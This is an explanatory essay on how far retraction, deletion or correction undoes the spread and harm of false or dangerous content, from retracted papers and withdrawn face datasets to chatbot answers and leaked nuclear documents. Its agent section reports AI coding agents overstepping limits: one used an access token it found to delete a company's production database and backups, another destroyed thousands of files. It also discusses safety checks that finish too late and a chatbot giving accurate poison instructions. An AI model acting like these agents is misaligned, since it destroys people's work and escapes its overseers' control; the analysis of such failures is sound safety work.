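The notice is even less likely to reach copies that people already have. Phil Davis, a publishing consultant writing in The Scholarly Kitchen (2012), searched for retracted papers outside publishers' sites, including in researchers' personal collections. He found many on laboratory websites, in library repositories and on sites selling supplements or surgery. Someone who has saved a PDF has little reason to check whether the journal has retracted it.

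### How much citations fall

Retraction greatly reduces how often researchers cite a paper. *Governing knowledge in the scientific community* (Furman, Jensen and Murray, 2012) compared biomedical papers retracted between 1972 and 2006 with similar papers still in good standing, and concluded that retraction causes an "immediate, severe, and long-lived decline" in citations. According to The Scholarly Kitchen, annual citations fell by 65% relative to the comparison papers, with a drop of 50% in the first year and 72% by the tenth.

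Neale and colleagues studied almost the same papers and found no significant difference in how often retracted and comparison papers were cited after the retraction. Furman explained in a comment on The Scholarly Kitchen's article that both results could be right. Papers that journals later retract tend to start out with more citations than the comparison papers, so their citations can fall by a large share and still be about as numerous.

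More recent data also show citations falling after retraction. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, matched 11,788 papers retracted between 2000 and 2021 with papers from the same journals and years. Before retraction, the retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as the matched papers. The ratio fell to 0.66 in the year after retraction and 0.47 a year later. Relative to the starting ratio, these are falls of about 49% and 64%, close to the earlier estimates.

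Some of this decline may have other causes. Doubts about a paper can spread before the journal acts, and a paper that attracted unusual attention might have faded anyway. But two studies covering different periods found that citations fell by about the same amount, so retraction probably has more than a small effect.

A 65% fall in later citations does not mean that retraction undoes 65% of the reuse, because many citations come before it. Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, studied about 7,800 retracted biomedical papers. On average, each had 12.9 citations before the year of its retraction, 2.7 during that year and 6.2 afterwards, or 21.8 in all. If retraction cut the later citations by 65%, there would otherwise have been 17.7 of them and 33.3 in total. A paper that nobody published would have none, so:

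U = (33.3 − 21.8) / (33.3 − 0) ≈ 0.35

By this rough estimate, retraction prevented about a third of the citations the papers would otherwise have received. Most of the rest came before the journal acted or in the same year. The estimate combines figures from two studies and counts every citation as harmful, including those that criticise the paper. It would also rise over time, because researchers had only a few years to cite the most recently retracted papers.

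### What the remaining citations say

Hsiao and Schneider found 13,252 passages that cited a paper after the year of its retraction, and only 722 of them (5.4%) mentioned the retraction. Researchers also cited the papers in much the same parts of their articles as before the retraction, mostly in the introduction and discussion.

A paper can cite retracted work and omit the retraction without relying on the false findings. *Does Science Self-Correct?*, by mattsclancy, reports that when Furman and colleagues read citations to 20 retracted papers, most either seemed aware of the retraction or did not build on the findings. An author might cite a retracted paper on stem cells only to show that the subject is important. In a study by John Budd and colleagues that Davis quotes, 78% of citations came in literature reviews or other background sections, and 16% discussed the retracted paper more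 substantively, sometimes as a basis for the new work. The background mentions still implied that the paper was valid.

False findings can also spread without a citation to the retracted paper. Hsiao and Schneider describe an earlier case study that followed one such paper through two generations of citations. Of 161 articles that cited work describing the retracted paper's methods or results, 23 relied on information from that paper without citing it directly, so checking their reference lists for retracted papers would not have revealed the problem.

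Researchers who cite a retracted paper often don't know it was retracted. *RetractoBot*, a University of Oxford project, emailed researchers who had cited retracted papers. In *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article*, DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre describe a randomised trial in which they assigned 15,921 retracted papers to an email group or a control group. Of the 15,667 authors who answered a survey question, 80.6% had not known about any of the retractions listed in the email.

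Almost 250,000 of the emails were deliverable, but they did not significantly reduce citations over the following year. This may be because they went to people who had already cited a paper, while many of the next citations would come from people who had not. If so, we can learn more from the trial about how hard it is to find future readers than about whether a warning works on those who read it.

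Publicity seems to make retractions more effective. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2025) found that highly cited papers lost more citations after retraction, both in number and as a proportion of what similar papers received. Their retractions also attracted more attention online. The best-known example is Andrew Wakefield's paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism, which *The Lancet* partly retracted in 2004 and fully retracted in 2010. In research that Hsiao and Schneider cite, 38% of citations to the paper between 2005 and 2010 acknowledged the retraction, rising to 72% between 2011 and 2018. The withdrawal of an ordinary chatbot answer is unlikely to get this kind of publicity.

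### Datasets that survived their removal

Retraction leaves the paper in place and attaches a warning. Deleting a file from its official website might seem more effective, since new users can no longer download it there. Collections of images for training face-recognition software show how other copies can keep it in use. (People also remove files for other reasons, as with designs for weapons.)

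Duke University took down DukeMTMC, a set of videos recorded on its campus, in June 2019 after a backlash over privacy and surveillance. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan found that at least 135 papers published after the takedown used the data (*Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*). Of those papers, 116 used derived datasets (ldodds, 2020, *The importance of tracking dataset retractions and updates*), which other researchers had made from the original. Deleting the original did not affect those versions.

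Microsoft removed its face dataset MS-Celeb-1M in the same month. It told the Financial Times that it had retired the website "because the research challenge is over", which gave other researchers no reason to stop using their copies. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) describes a cleaned version that a group at Imperial College London was offering, with the faces already detected and aligned, along with models trained on it. The study used this version for its own experiments.

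In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan later analysed nearly 1,000 papers that cited these two datasets or a third, Labeled Faces in the Wild. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) summarises their work and reports that both withdrawn datasets remained widely available on file-sharing sites and as derivatives. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* says that a derived dataset can also lose the warnings that came with the original. It gives the example of researchers who added masks to the faces during the pandemic to improve face recognition.

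These counts can't be used to calculate what share of reuse the takedowns prevented, because they don't show how many papers would have used the datasets if they had stayed online. Some evidence suggests that use declined. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found four projects on the code-sharing site GitHub using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with 21 in an earlier count made after its withdrawal. The two counts may have used different search methods, and neither would include private projects.

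### Errors fixed only at the source

Software developers have a similar problem when they copy code. A developer whose program loads a shared library can get a fix by installing the library's next version, but faulty lines pasted into the program stay there until someone finds and edits them. The library's maintainers usually have no record of who copied the code, so they can't notify those people.

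The nearest available measurement concerns the technical documents that programmers work from. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) searched a sample of web pages for 2,321 confirmed errors in Internet standards, which specify how devices communicate. At least 60 (2.6%) still appeared on pages collected more than a month after someone reported them. One gave the wrong number, 51 instead of 53, for a setting in DHCP, the system that gives devices their network addresses. A programmer who copied it could write software that misread messages from other devices, though Gracia did not check whether anyone had.

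The result depends heavily on the date assigned to each correction. When Gracia counted from each correction's last update instead of the first report, only two errors remained, mainly because a technical migration in 2019 had updated many records. The sample also covered less than 1% of the English-language collection it came from, so there may be many more copies elsewhere.

Gracia found a higher rate for errors in European Union laws. Of 1,764 mistakes that the EU had officially corrected in French or Italian texts, at least 124 (7%) still appeared on web pages, 91% of them on sites outside the EU's control. For instance, the French text of one directive originally required companies to keep certain records for at least one year, which the correction changed to two. The EU can publish the right number on its own website but cannot edit copies on other sites, such as a law firm's.

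### How quickly a takedown has to come

On social media, a takedown prevents only the views that a post would have received afterwards. How many that is depends on the delay and on the post's half-life, the time it takes to get half the views it will ever get. If attention fades at a steady rate, the share of views still to come is

share prevented = 2^(−t / h)

where t is the delay before removal and h is the half-life. The table applies this formula to invented half-lives.

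| Half-life of the post | Views prevented by removal after 1 hour | Views prevented by removal after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 25% | Almost none |
| 6 hours | 89% | 6% |
| 1 day | 97% | 50% |
| 1 week | 99.6% | 91% |

A rule that platforms must remove harmful posts within a day would therefore prevent many views of a video that people keep finding for weeks, but almost none of a post that most of its audience sees within an hour. Views of real posts decline less smoothly than the formula assumes. A celebrity can bring an old post to a second audience by sharing it, and a late removal would then prevent more views than the formula predicts.

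The formula also assumes that removal stops all further views. This is roughly true of reposts that only link to the original, because they stop working when it disappears, but screenshots and re-uploaded videos remain available. Suppose a platform removes a post after one half-life, when half the views are still to come. If 40% of those remaining views would come through screenshots and re-uploads, removal prevents only 30% of all views (0.5 × 0.6).

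Scientific papers attract attention much more slowly, but journals can still act after most of it has passed. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* describes a 2026 preprint about 172 clinical trial papers by one nutrition researcher, Zatollah Asemi. Critics reported problems with all of them in 2019. Journals retracted 23, put other notices on 79 and left 70 unmarked. Citations peaked between 45 and 65 months after publication, and the notices came an average of five years after publication. The preprint found little evidence that any type of notice changed how often researchers cited the papers.

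This seems to contradict the large declines that Furman and colleagues and Mohasel Arjomandi found. The delay may explain part of the difference, since half the retractions in Furman and colleagues' study came within two years of publication. With only 23 retracted papers, the preprint might also have missed a moderate effect. Its authors believe the results apply more widely because the papers appeared in 65 journals, but Jodi Schneider, who worked on several of the studies above, was less convinced.

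*Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* cites evidence that online attention to a retracted paper peaks around the first month of its retraction. A researcher who starts work on the subject a year later will probably have missed the discussion and will depend on the paper's retraction label.

### Why a private chat is different

A chatbot's answer usually has one reader, who may finish it within a minute. Deleting the answer after an hour would therefore prevent almost no new reading, whereas deleting a public post after an hour might keep most of its potential audience from seeing it. Deleting the answer could still prevent some reuse, because people often return to a conversation to copy a paragraph, look up a number or send a colleague the link.

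The chatbot company also knows which account received the answer. Journals have no list of everyone who read a retracted paper, which is why *RetractoBot* had to search for authors who had cited one. The company could show the user a correction the next time they opened the conversation. The user could then warn anyone they had forwarded the answer to, though the company could not make them do so.

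Other people can reply to a false public post or report it, but only the user sees a private answer, so an error that the safety check misses may stay there indefinitely. A model can also give the same false answer to thousands of people in separate conversations. Deleting it from one conversation would leave the others unchanged, much as deleting the DukeMTMC dataset from Duke's website left the derived versions in use.

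### AI systems as reusers

The text that AI companies use to train their models can include work that its publishers have since withdrawn. Gracia searched peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training language models, and found about 12,200 retracted papers, about a third of those he looked for. For 79% of a sample of these papers, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. He also cites earlier research in which chatbots failed to flag retracted papers.

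A model does not necessarily repeat an uncorrected error in its training data. Gracia asked five models 59 questions about EU laws whose original text contained a serious error, without giving them the text. In 57% of cases the models gave neither the original nor the corrected version. In the rest, they gave the erroneous version 45% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. He also predicted that a model trained on legal texts would prefer the errors more strongly than the general model it was based on, but he did not find this. The wrong answers may therefore have come from somewhere other than the datasets he examined.

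The same models did much better when the correction came with the text. Gracia showed them both versions of each passage and asked which one applied. Without labels, they chose the corrected version 53% of the time. When each version had a date and a label saying whether it was the original or the correction, the four larger models chose correctly 99% to 100% of the time, and the smallest 65%. This was an easy test, because the labels nearly gave away the answer. Still, it suggests that applications could help by marking a rejected answer as rejected when they keep it in the conversation history or let a second model continue from it.

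A model may also spread a claim without endorsing it. In *When Generated Information Returns* (October 2026), Liu simulated small communities in which AI models wrote short articles from a mixture of true and false accounts. The study covered 12 facts and four models, with two articles in each of five rounds. From the third round, half the communities received their own previous articles as part of their source material, while the others received outside accounts of the same length.

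In the last round, the complete false claim appeared in 92 of 96 articles in the communities that reused their own work, compared with 85 of 96 in the others, a difference of 7.29 percentage points. Explicit endorsement of the claim fell from 22 articles to 14, or 8.33 points. For example, a model might write that a NASA briefing took place in Houston according to most community posts, instead of stating it as fact. This wording is more cautious, but it still gives the next writer the wrong city.

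One model, Kimi, accounted for six of the seven additional articles with false claims. The totals for the other three models changed by at most one article each. The claim was also very common in both groups because Liu kept supplying three times as many false accounts as true ones from outside.

Liu's comparison tests recirculation without retracting or deleting any articles. A further experiment comes somewhat closer to testing withdrawal. Liu took earlier articles that mentioned a false claim without endorsing or rejecting it, and replaced the false detail with a vague phrase, such as "one location" for Houston. Models then wrote new articles from either the original or the edited versions. For the 12 main facts, the false claim appeared without a rejection in 35 of 48 articles based on the originals and 36 of 48 based on the edited versions. In a repeat, the count was 36 in both groups.

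The edits made so little difference because the outside accounts still contained the false details. One model wrote that most posts placed the briefing in Houston, even though Liu had removed the city from the earlier article. In both runs of a separate set of test cases, removing a false quotation did stop one model from repeating it. Deleting a false answer from a conversation should likewise do more to stop a model from repeating it if the claim does not also appear in the user's messages, a search result or an uploaded document.

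## When the reader acts before or despite the withdrawal

Some chatbot answers do harm only when someone acts on them, for instance by taking the wrong dose or running a faulty command. Withdrawal cannot prevent the harm if the user has already acted, or sees that the answer is gone and acts on it anyway. A faster safety check means more answers are withdrawn before users act on them, but it doesn't make users more likely to heed the withdrawal.

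### Acting before the withdrawal

A simple model shows how much timing matters. Consider only the people who would act on a harmful answer if it stayed on the screen. Suppose they take a time m to act on average, and that their chance of acting in the next second is the same however long they have already waited (an exponential distribution). If the product withdraws the answer after a time w, a share e^(−w/m) of them have not yet acted. If the withdrawal stops a fraction c of those people, then

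share of harmful actions prevented = c × e^(−w/m)

Suppose the withdrawal comes after 30 seconds and stops half of the people who haven't yet acted. If people take ten minutes on average to act, perhaps because they have to find a medicine first, the withdrawal prevents 48% of the harmful actions. If they take 20 seconds on average, as they might when pasting a command into a terminal, it prevents only 11%. The table shows what the developer would gain from a faster check or a more convincing notice. All the inputs are illustrative.

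| Withdrawal | Prevented if people take 20 seconds on average | Prevented if people take 10 minutes on average |
|---|---|---|
| After 30 seconds, stops half of those who haven't acted | 11% | 48% |
| After 5 seconds, stops half | 39% | 50% |
| After 30 seconds, stops 90% | 20% | 86% |

When people act quickly, a faster check helps most. When they act slowly, it makes almost no difference, and the developer would do better to improve the notice. (No notice is likely to stop someone who wanted the answer in order to cause harm, so c would be close to zero for that person.)

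Real users need a few seconds to read before they can act, so the model overestimates how many act almost immediately. The people who wait longest may also be the most cautious and the easiest to stop, in which case c would rise with the delay.

Phishing emails suggest how quickly people can act on a harmful text. The telecoms company Verizon (2024) reported that the median time for users to fall for one is less than 60 seconds. In the model, a median of 60 seconds corresponds to an average of 87 seconds. A withdrawal after 30 seconds that stopped half the people who had not yet acted would then prevent 35% of the harmful actions. But phishing emails often try to rush people, so users probably take longer to act on most chatbot advice.

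### Agents that act in the middle of an answer

AI agents can act much faster than people. An agent is a model that can use tools, such as a program for sending email or running commands. *Optimizing Agentic Language Model Inference via Speculative Tool Calls* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which the model writes a structured request that names the tool and supplies its inputs, stops while the application runs the tool, and continues when it receives the result. An agent may therefore have sent several emails before it writes the last paragraph of its answer, and a check on the finished answer would come too late to stop any of them.

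A check on the user's request can also finish too late if it runs alongside the model, as it does by default in OpenAI's toolkit for building agents. Suppose the check takes three seconds, and after one second the model calls a shop's payment system to refund a fraudulent order. When the check rejects the request, the toolkit raises an error that halts the agent. The application can then delete everything the agent wrote, but the payment system has already sent the money, and the error does not recover it.

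*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) explains this by dividing an agent's state into its context (the text it works from) and the state of the outside world. An application can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but it can restore the outside world only if the agent's actions are reversible. A more capable model would not remove that limit.

In the formula, c is close to 1 for an agent, because a halted program cannot continue. The result depends almost entirely on whether the check finishes before the agent acts. If an agent takes two seconds on average to make a harmful tool call, a three-second check running alongside it would prevent only 22% of those calls.

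Waiting does not help if the request was harmless but the agent chose a harmful way to carry it out. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* therefore advises developers to put checks next to the tool that has the effect, and to require a person's approval before sensitive actions such as cancelling an order. AWS also recommends checking what an agent is about to send to a tool, which checks on the model alone do not cover. The automatic tool checks in OpenAI's toolkit do not apply to its built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and editing files, so a developer who relied on those checks could leave some of the riskiest actions unchecked.

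An accident in April 2026 shows how little time there can be to withdraw an output. A coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, along with the backups stored with it. According to Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent was trying to fix something unrelated and had found an access token on the user's computer. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the deletion took a single API call to Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, and caused a 30-hour outage. Deleting the agent's text ten seconds later would not have prevented the loss.

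An interruption can prevent more harm when the harm builds up gradually. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes another coding agent that allegedly destroyed a developer's work. If it deleted the files at a steady rate, stopping it after ten seconds would have saved about 90% of them.

### Acting despite the withdrawal

Mock-jury research is useful here because jurors have to make a decision as well as form a belief. In the meta-analysis by Steblay and colleagues, a judge's instruction to disregard evidence did not remove its effect on verdicts, though giving a reason may have helped. The kind of reason probably matters too, since jurors in the wiretap experiment disregarded an inaudible recording but not an illegal one. A notice that an answer broke the company's rules would therefore probably stop fewer people from acting on it than a notice that it gave the wrong dose.

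Steblay and colleagues also found that evidence became more influential when a lawyer contested it and the judge allowed it. *Beyond Instructions to Disregard* suggests that an objection might backfire because it shows jurors that the lawyer is worried about the testimony, which makes the testimony seem more important. Similarly, a chatbot that hid an answer for a second check and then restored it might make the user more confident in acting on it, even if the check had looked only for dangerous content and not for errors.

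Some evidence is also harder to disregard. In two experiments by Pickel, Karam and Warner (2009), mock jurors ignored inadmissible evidence when it was neutral, but when it was unusual, they favoured conviction more than a control group did. If chatbot users respond the same way, withdrawing an unusual answer about a medicine might not stop it from affecting their decisions, even where withdrawing a neutral one would.

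A user about to swallow a pill has more reason to heed a warning than a mock juror, who decides the fate of someone else, usually a fictional defendant. *Refuting Spurious COVID-19 Treatment Claims Reduces Demand and Misinformation Sharing* (MacFarlane, Tay and colleagues, 2020) came closer to the user's situation by measuring how much people would pay for a treatment.

The 678 American participants all read an article about nutrition and the immune system. Three of the four groups read a version that also contained false claims by an invented expert that vitamin E could prevent and cure COVID-19. One of these three groups then read a tentative refutation, which said there was no conclusive evidence for the claims. Another read a stronger refutation, which explained the misleading techniques in the article. Participants then bid for a bottle of vitamin E capsules with an imaginary $5, and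 chose whether to like, share, flag or ignore a social media post recommending vitamin E as a treatment.

| What participants read | Average bid | Liked or shared the post |
|---|---|---|
| General article only | $2.08 | 50.0% |
| Article with false claims | $2.22 | 59.1% |
| False claims, then tentative refutation | $1.82 | 41.7% |
| False claims, then stronger refutation | $1.67 | 26.6% |

Compared with leaving the claims uncorrected, the tentative refutation lowered bids by 18% and the stronger one by 25%. The difference between the two refutations was not statistically significant for bids. The tentative refutation's effect on bids was significant only after adjusting for participants' attitudes to supplements and concern about COVID-19. The stronger refutation clearly worked better for liking and sharing.

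Participants in the auction bought the capsules at the price they had bid if their bid was at least as high as a random amount between nothing and $5. The average bids imply that 44% of people who read the uncorrected claims would have bought the capsules, compared with 33% of those who also read the stronger refutation afterward. The refutation therefore stopped about a quarter of the purchases. If c were 0.25 instead of 0.5, the withdrawal in the ten-minute example would prevent 24% of the harmful actions instead of 48%.

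This is only a rough guide to c, because many purchases had nothing to do with the false claims. Judging by the average bid in the group that never saw the claims, 42% would have bought the capsules anyway. The claims did not raise bids significantly, so the experiment can't show how much of their effect on demand the refutations undid. MacFarlane and colleagues think the general article may explain the lack of a significant rise, since it mentioned vitamin E's role in immune function and so was not fully neutral.

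The results for the social media post are more informative about harm, because the false claims made people significantly more likely to promote the post. Both refutations reduced liking and sharing to below the level in the group that never saw the claims, so U is greater than 1. However, the hint about immune function may have raised that group's level.

The auction was hypothetical, although earlier experiments by some of the same researchers gave comparable results when people bid real money. Participants also read the claims, read the refutation and bid with no delay between the steps, whereas someone who buys a supplement a week after a chatbot withdrew its recommendation has had time to forget why it was withdrawn.

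### Reversible and irreversible actions

The formula above treats actions as final, but people can sometimes undo them. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for fully restoring the previous state: a complete record of that state exists, the person or agent can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

An email that a chatbot has drafted but not sent meets all three conditions, because the user can delete the draft. A sent email fails the third condition. So does a disclosed secret, and no backup can make the people who read it forget. A medicine fails the second condition once someone has swallowed it, because knowing what was in their blood beforehand does not let them return it to that state.

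Many actions fall between these extremes. Zhai and colleagues class them as "compensable", meaning that something can make up for them at a cost, such as cancelling a booked ticket for a fee. They include sent emails because the sender can follow up with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi, however, put deliberately sending content to outsiders in their least reversible class. Which class fits better depends on what the email contains. A second message can repair most of the harm from giving a wrong meeting time, but not from disclosing a client's medical records.

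Many of the tools that agents use seem to take irreversible actions. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools with help from AI, and put 115 (21%) in the least reversible of five classes. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, 75 ratings stayed the same, 67 moved to a less reversible class and six moved to a more reversible one. The share of irreversible tools may therefore be higher than 21%, though a reviewer outside the project might disagree with both sets of ratings.

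Reversing an action can also do harm. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let someone else edit it afterwards, and then restored the original. This removed the agent's changes but also destroyed the other person's work. Merging the versions instead kept the later work when the two had edited separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. An application that automatically reverses everything an agent did when a check fails could therefore harm anyone else who had been working on the same files.

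*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with long-term memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back an agent's decisions. Even fewer offered a way to undo effects outside the agent's memory, such as a payment.

### When a warning does more good than deletion

If an action is reversible, a withdrawal can still help people who have already taken it, provided it leads them to undo it. Let r be the share of completed actions that people reverse because of the notice. Then

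share undone = c × e^(−w/m) + r × (1 − e^(−w/m))

In the 20-second example, 78% of people had acted before the withdrawal. If the notice led half of them to reverse the action in time to avoid the harm (r = 0.5), the share undone would rise from 11% to 50%. With silent deletion, r is probably close to zero because the user doesn't know there is anything to reverse. If the action is irreversible, r is zero regardless of the notice.

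A warning can come with a remedy, as Railway's handling of deleted data shows. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee explained that the company waited 48 hours before erasing data deleted through its website and emailed the user a link to restore it. Deletions sent directly by software, as in the PocketOS accident, took effect immediately. After that accident, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that these deletions would also wait 48 hours. A user warned within that time can recover all the data, but removing the agent's text from the screen would not restore any of it.

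Abdelwahab says PocketOS got its database back, although the AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists significant data loss. Railway keeps disaster backups in a separate location. A customer whose host had none would have had to rebuild the data from other records.

Deleting the answer can make the harm harder to repair. Someone who has taken too much of a medicine needs to tell a doctor how much, and may have taken that number from the chatbot's answer. Someone who has run a faulty command needs to see it to reverse it. A notice in such cases should therefore repeat the instruction, mark it as wrong and say what to do next. Applications that use agents should likewise keep a record of every tool call when they erase a conversation, because *Always-On Agents* points out that a system can't reverse an action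 unless it recorded the necessary details at the time.

A warning can sometimes limit the damage even from an irreversible action. A person who has typed a password into a fake website can't take it back, but can change it before anyone uses it. A person who has taken a double dose can at least skip the next one and call a doctor. These remedies often work only if taken soon, so a prompt warning matters even when it comes too late to prevent the action.

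## True but dangerous technical information

Accurate but dangerous information poses a different problem from the false claims in most of the experiments above. Someone who has taken the wrong dose will usually be glad to be told. But someone who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon wants accurate instructions, and if the chatbot gave them, no honest follow-up message can make those instructions less useful.

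### Why a correction cannot help

Accurate instructions stay accurate after the product deletes them, so a developer could discredit them only by lying. But the user might check them elsewhere, and once people learned that the product lied about such instructions, they would have less reason to believe its true corrections about medicines.

Correcting a mistake in dangerous instructions makes things worse, because a notice that identified the error and gave the right answer would fix that part of the instructions.

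Deleting the answer can also make the reader more confident in it. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes a chatbot's long set of laboratory instructions in which experts found technical inaccuracies. A user who gets such an answer may not know whether it would work, and could take its removal as a sign that it would. That is often a poor inference, because a filter triggered by the subject deletes useless instructions as well as working ones, but the user may not know that. People may also want a text more after it is removed, as they did in the experiments on censored speeches. A notice about dangerous content should therefore not reveal which part of the answer triggered the filter.

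### What readers remember

Some people come across dangerous information by accident, such as a student who asks about a historical attack and gets more detail than the question needed. The student has no reason to study the text and will probably forget most of it.

People remember the gist of a text longer than its exact details. In 1967, the psychologist Jacqueline Sachs played people recorded passages and then tested them on one sentence, which she sometimes changed. Immediately after hearing the original sentence, people noticed changes in both wording and meaning. After about 80 more syllables, or roughly half a minute, they still noticed most changes in meaning but could hardly detect changes in wording alone. Walter Kintsch and colleagues found a similar pattern over four days in 1990. Readers of short stories forgot the wording and kept some memory of the individual ideas, while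 their memory of the situation in the story barely declined.

The wording of a set of instructions matters little, but quantities and the order of steps matter a lot, and readers can't work those out from the gist. Someone who reads a cake recipe once may remember a week later that it used olive oil instead of butter, but not how much oil or how long the cake took to bake. These experiments used harmless stories and passages, so applying their findings to weapon instructions is an extrapolation.

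The length of the instructions matters because longer ones are harder to remember in full. Suppose, as a simple model, that a procedure works only if the person gets k exact details right, and that they remember each one with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of remembering all of them is p^k.

| Exact details needed | If the person remembers each with 90% probability | If the person remembers each with 50% probability |
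|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% |
| 5 | 59% | 3% |
| 20 | 12% | About one in a million |

A short idea, such as using olive oil instead of butter, may need no exact details. Anyone who remembers the gist then has everything they need, so deleting the text after they have read it undoes almost none of the harm. But if the reader has only memory to rely on, deleting a long procedure could undo most of the harm, even after they have read every word.

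The model underestimates the risk from people who intend to use the instructions, because they can look for the details they have forgotten. Someone who remembers half the details and can find 80% of the rest elsewhere ends up with 90% of them. For a procedure with 20 details, that raises the chance of having them all from one in a million to 12%.

Expertise also helps people remember. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess positions to a master and to weaker players for five seconds. The master could reproduce far more of a position than the weaker players when it came from a real game, but not when the pieces were placed at random. A trained chemist may similarly see a few familiar operations in a procedure where a beginner sees 20 separate facts. A person who asked for the instructions to use them also has a strong reason to study them closely, and may not be relying on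 memory.

The number of readers who forget dangerous information is a poor guide to how much harm deleting it prevents. Suppose 1,000 people see a dangerous procedure before the product deletes it, and ten of them intend to use it. If 900 of the other 990 forget it but only one of the ten does, about 90% of readers have forgotten it. But if all the harm would have come from those ten, deletion has prevented only a tenth of it.

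### Documents taken off public websites

Researchers can't ethically give people working weapon instructions to see what happens, so the closest evidence comes from sensitive documents that the US government tried to withdraw after they appeared on public websites.

In March 2006, the US government opened a website for documents captured in Iraq, under pressure from Republicans in Congress. Fox News reported that the director of national intelligence had warned at the time that nobody knew what was in them. In September, the site began posting papers about Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War. Experts said about a dozen of them amounted to a basic guide to building an atom bomb, according to *U.S. analysts had flagged atomic data on Web site* (Broad, 2006). Scientists at an American weapons laboratory complained in October, and the government removed two papers. It closed the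 site about two weeks later, on 2 November, after questions from The New York Times.

The nuclear papers had been online for up to two months. There seems to be no public count of downloads, so we don't know how much of the harm the shutdown prevented. It did stop new visitors from getting the papers from the official site, which may have prevented some harm. NPR's *U.S. Site Suspended for Posting Nuclear Documents* (2006) cited reports that some of the information went beyond what was easily available online, but noted that the danger was in dispute. The closure also came with headlines about a bomb guide, which gave anyone who had already saved part of the archive a reason to search it for nuclear papers. The archive drew on millions of pages, mostly in Arabic.

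The removal in 2009 is better documented. On 7 May, the Government Printing Office mistakenly posted a 266-page list of civilian nuclear sites, including maps and diagrams of some buildings. The Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit group, found the list and republished it on 1 June. The printing office took down its own copy the next day, after it had been online for 26 days. *Publication of House Document 111-37 on U.S. Nuclear Sites* (Ogden, 2009) describes how staff deleted the file from five web servers and cleared the remaining copies from the servers' memory.

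By then, people around the world had downloaded tens of thousands of copies, according to Secrecy News (2009), the federation's newsletter. *Managing Sensitive Information* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, says that several websites still had the list in October. The State Department got at least one of them to remove it. A department official also asked the federation to take down its copy, while admitting that this would make no practical difference, and the federation agreed as a favour.

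Even paper copies were hard to get back. The printing office had printed more than 900 and shipped about 240 before it recalled them. By December, it had about 670 in a safe, roughly the number it had never shipped, so few of the shipped copies seem to have come back.

Yet the copying seems to have done no damage. Officials told GAO that most of the nuclear information in the list was already public, although collecting it in one document made it sensitive. The agencies did not formally assess the harm after the release because they had checked the list for security risks beforehand, so this conclusion depends partly on the judgement of the people who approved the list. If they were right, there was almost no harm to undo, even though the 2009 removal failed to recover most of the copies.

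In 2013, removing the design files for a 3D-printed handgun from one website did little to stop people who wanted them from getting them. Defense Distributed, a Texas group, released the files on 5 May. The State Department demanded their removal on 8 May, according to *3-D Printing and Firearms Revisited*, and the group complied the next day. Smithsonian Magazine reported that people had downloaded the plans 100,000 times in the first two days. Macpherson (2013) reported in *Blueprints for 3D handgun take refuge in Pirate Bay* that the files were also on a file-sharing site by 10 May.

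Defense Distributed sued for the right to republish the 3D-printed gun files. In 2016, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to allow this while the case continued. It reasoned that national security "might be permanently harmed" by publication, while the group's constitutional rights "might be temporarily harmed" by the delay (quoted in Popular Science's *3D-Printed Gun Files Aren't Free Speech, Court Rules*). Weinberg explains that if the State Department turned out to be right about the danger, taking the files down again could not reverse the harm. A dissenting judge thought the government had shown too little concern for free speech.

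The files later went back online briefly before another court blocked their release. Blackman (2020), a lawyer for the group, writes that people downloaded them thousands of times in that period and that they were still readily available two years later. Lawsuits over printable-gun files were continuing in August 2026.

Unlike these documents, a chatbot's answer usually has only one reader, so there may be no other copies for strangers to find and pass on. If that reader has only memory to rely on, deleting a long answer could undo more of the harm than the 2013 takedown did. But the reader asked for the answer, and the chatbot wrote it to fit the question, whereas someone browsing the Iraqi archive had to find the dangerous papers among many irrelevant ones.

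### ChatGPT's answers on poisons and biological weapons

On 25 July 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons since the previous summer, and that it had given some of them detailed answers. Experts who later reviewed the conversations judged some answers "deadly accurate" (Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). The Journal, whose sources included current and former employees of AI companies, described the instructions as simple enough for a high school student to follow. OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities.

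OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions were about poisons. It said it designs its models to refuse harmful requests, tests them before release, and can identify and disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information. It also said it refers users to law enforcement when it considers the danger credible. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds that executives reportedly told staff the models should not refuse too often, because this could block health researchers.

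The bans could not undo what the users had already learned, but they stopped those accounts from getting more help. It is unclear how many of the users wanted to hurt anyone. Some may have been curious, or testing whether the chatbot would refuse.

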